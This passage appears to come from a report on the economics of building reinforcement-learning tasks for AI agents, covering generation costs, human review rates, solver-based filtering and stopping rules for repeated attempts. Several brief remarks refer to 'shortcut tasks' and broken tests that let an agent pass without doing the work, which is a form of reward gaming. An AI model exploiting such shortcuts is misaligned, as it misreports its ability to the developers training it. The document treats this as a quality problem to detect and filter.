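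Generating a task usually costs much less than having a frontier agent attempt it 16 times. In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer, at $0.93 to $1.01 per accepted task. That price covers writing three candidates at a time, checking them against fixed rules, having a language model judge them, and testing them in a container, but not the later attempts used to measure the learner's pass rate. The pipeline produced over 24,000 candidates, and nearly 3,000 entered the final training set. If the price applies to each of the 24,000, each task in the final set cost about $8, excluding those later attempts.

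Other pipelines report similar amounts. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) spent $302 on 1,118 simulated app environments, or $0.27 each, including the 17% that failed its own verification but stayed in the set. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports generation costs of $4.10 per environment and $0.18 per task, and counts training attempts separately. In *EnactToM*, writing a candidate cost $0.74, but each accepted task cost $9.70 because the pipeline made about 13 candidates for every one it kept.

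### What human review costs

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three developers review each of 1,699 tasks, or 5,097 reviews in total. For SWE-Bench Pro, it had five engineers review each of 286 flagged tasks, or 1,430 reviews. Reviewing all 731 public tasks the same way would have taken another 2,225 reviews. OpenAI did not publish the cost of either project.

Oliva and colleagues' researchers spent 880 hours applying the SWE-bench Verified scales, or about half an hour per rating, including discussions. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), professional annotators averaged an hour per task when checking automated verdicts on coding agents' work. *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark on translating data-science code, paid experienced annotators $24 an hour. They needed 15 minutes to verify a short translation and an hour for a whole project. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* offers $100 an hour, plus bonuses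 of up to $150 an hour, to engineers who attempt tasks so that researchers can compare agents with people.

At half an hour per review, the SWE-bench Verified reviews would have taken about 2,700 hours and cost $64,000 or $267,000, depending on which of the two hourly rates is used. That is $128 or $534 for each of the 500 tasks in the final benchmark. The SWE-Bench Pro reviews probably took longer, because the engineers also read an automated analysis. At an hour each, they would have cost $34,000 or $143,000.

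These estimates may be too low for tasks on a computer screen. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark built from recordings of people using desktop software, each of the 850 recordings took four hours to make and just over three hours to review. The project took 6,078 hours, three times the original estimate, because the team added review passes while settling on common standards.

Having a person attempt a task can be cheaper than running a frontier agent many more times. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of web research tasks that end in a finished document, estimates three hours per task at $15 an hour, or $45 for one person's attempt. Three hours from an engineer at METR's base rate would cost $300, while 84 more agent attempts at $4 each cost $336. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and companies that sell training tasks, report that buyers often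 want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One founder said a task with no successes could still be acceptable if a second annotator solved it without seeing the answer.

### The cost of not filtering

Without a filter, the 370 tasks that never pass go into training and use up attempts. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that each task costs $480 per training run, assuming 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens. Using the task in five runs would cost $2,400. The three founded Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks. Their estimate uses the retail price of an older model, Grok 4, so a lab's own costs may be considerably lower.

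If the solver and learner cost the same per attempt, the comparison with the filter doesn't depend on the price. One run with 64 attempts per task would use 23,680 attempts on the 370 tasks. The filter uses 8,140, so it saves more attempts than it uses within the first run. But it also removes 44 hard tasks, most of which would have produced some successes in groups of 64 attempts.

Filtering may not be worth the money when the learner is small and the reference solver is expensive. With groups of eight attempts per task, the 370 tasks waste 2,960 attempts on each pass through the pool. If a solver attempt costs ten times as much as a learner attempt, the filter recovers its cost only after about 27 passes. A developer in this position would do better to filter by the learner's own results, which training produces anyway.

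*SCALECUA* suggests how much a learner can gain from training mostly on useful tasks. Lv and colleagues first drop tasks outside a set range of pass rates, such as 10% to 90%. They then keep a running average of the learner's success on each remaining task and most often choose tasks whose average is near 50%. Their agent solved 68.7% of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, compared with 63.7% when trained without this selection method.

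Faulty rewards also cost money, but this filter prevents few of them because it keeps nearly all of the shortcut tasks. On Erdil and colleagues' figures, training on the pool's 30 shortcut tasks would cost $14,400 per run. Having a model review one successful attempt for each kept task is much cheaper. In *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 judged recordings for about $0.40 each, which would come to roughly $230 for all 586 tasks. But on the benchmark's harder recordings, it rejected 28% of the successful ones and accepted 10% of the failures, so a developer should probably treat its verdict as a reason to recheck a task before deleting it.

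### Cheaper ways to filter

The simplest way to save compute and labour is to run the least demanding checks first. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of coding tasks in ten human languages, describes four layers of review in this order. Fixed rules first check the files, the container and the reference solution. A small language model then judges whether an agent could infer everything the tests require. Only tasks that pass both layers go to a human reviewer, and a more senior reviewer then repeats the review. Some faults can be detected without judgement. For example, Zhou and colleagues discard any task whose performance thresholds are in the wrong order, such as a gold-medal score that is easier to reach than a silver one.

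Suppose two model judges performed as well on the pool as Aggarwal and Hu's judges did on coding tasks, flagging 89% of the impossible tasks and 4% of the sound ones. They would remove 240 impossible tasks and 28 sound ones, reducing the solver's attempts from 8,140 to about 4,100. At $4 an attempt, that would save $16,000, so the judges would be worth using if they cost less than $16 per task.

Whether human review should come before or after the solver depends on reviewers' wages. A useful rule is to start with the check that costs least per rejected task. The solver costs about $33 per task and rejects 41%, or $79 per rejection. Suppose one reviewer spends half an hour on each task, misses 30% of the broken ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Each rejection then costs about $45 at $24 an hour and $187 at $100 an hour, so the cheaper reviewer should work before the solver and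 the more expensive one after it. The rule is only a rough guide because the two checks catch some of the same faults.

Before paying for more attempts, a developer should have someone read a random sample of the discarded tasks. If almost all of the sampled tasks are broken, more attempts would be wasted. Reading 100 tasks takes about 52 hours and costs $1,300 to $5,200, compared with $128,000 for raising the attempt limit to 100.

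Reading all 414 discarded tasks would cost $5,200 to $21,700. If many of them are sound, the same reviewer would restore about 130 sound tasks, at $40 to $167 each, but would also let 81 broken ones back in. About 90 of the restored sound tasks would still be too hard for the solver, so a learner no stronger than the solver could not yet use them.

Retesting discarded tasks makes most sense when a stronger solver is available. Giving the old solver another 16 attempts at each discarded task would recover about 25 hard tasks, at roughly $1,040 per recovered task. If a new solver passed the hard tasks half the time and those beyond the old solver 20% of the time, it would recover about 141 tasks at around $140 each, assuming the same price per attempt.

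Failed attempts can also be used to make new tasks. Lv and colleagues' pipeline finds the agent's first wrong step and splits the task into easier ones with their own tests. It also combines tasks the agent solved into harder ones. Adding these new tasks raised the OSWorld score from 64.6% to 68.7%.

### When one more attempt is worth its price

Suppose a task has failed k times. Let c be the price of another attempt, q_k the chance that it succeeds and that the task is sound, and V the value of a rescued task. The attempt is worth making if

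q_k × V > c

The table shows how valuable a rescued task from the original pool would have to be, at $4 an attempt.

| Failures so far | Chance that the next attempt rescues a sound task | A rescued task must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | $36 |
| 8 | 0.98% | $410 |
| 16 | 0.53% | $750 |
| 32 | 0.25% | $1,600 |
| 50 | 0.10% | $3,900 |
| 100 | 0.008% | $50,000 |

A rescued task is worth no more than the cost of replacing it. In this pool, making 16 attempts at each of 1,000 new candidates yields 56 hard tasks. One hard task therefore costs about $600, including $1 per candidate for generation, and the ordinary tasks add no further cost. At that value, the developer should stop after about 12 attempts and generate new tasks. Lowering the price to $0.26 an attempt raises the limit only to about 19, because replacements become cheaper too.

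More attempts make sense when the generator can't produce a replacement. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to buy. If rescuing a task saves a $2,000 purchase, the developer should continue to about 37 attempts. If the learner is too weak to use hard tasks, a rescued task is worth little for now, and a few attempts are enough.

A developer can use the pipeline's own records to estimate the chance that more attempts will rescue an unsolved task, by counting how many such tasks each further round solves. In Ivison and colleagues' test, going from four attempts to eight raised the share of solved tasks from 57% to 60%. If attempts on each task had stopped at the first success, each newly solved task would have taken about 56 attempts, or roughly $220 at $4 per attempt. If half of those successes came from shortcuts or broken tests, each sound task rescued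 would have cost about $450.
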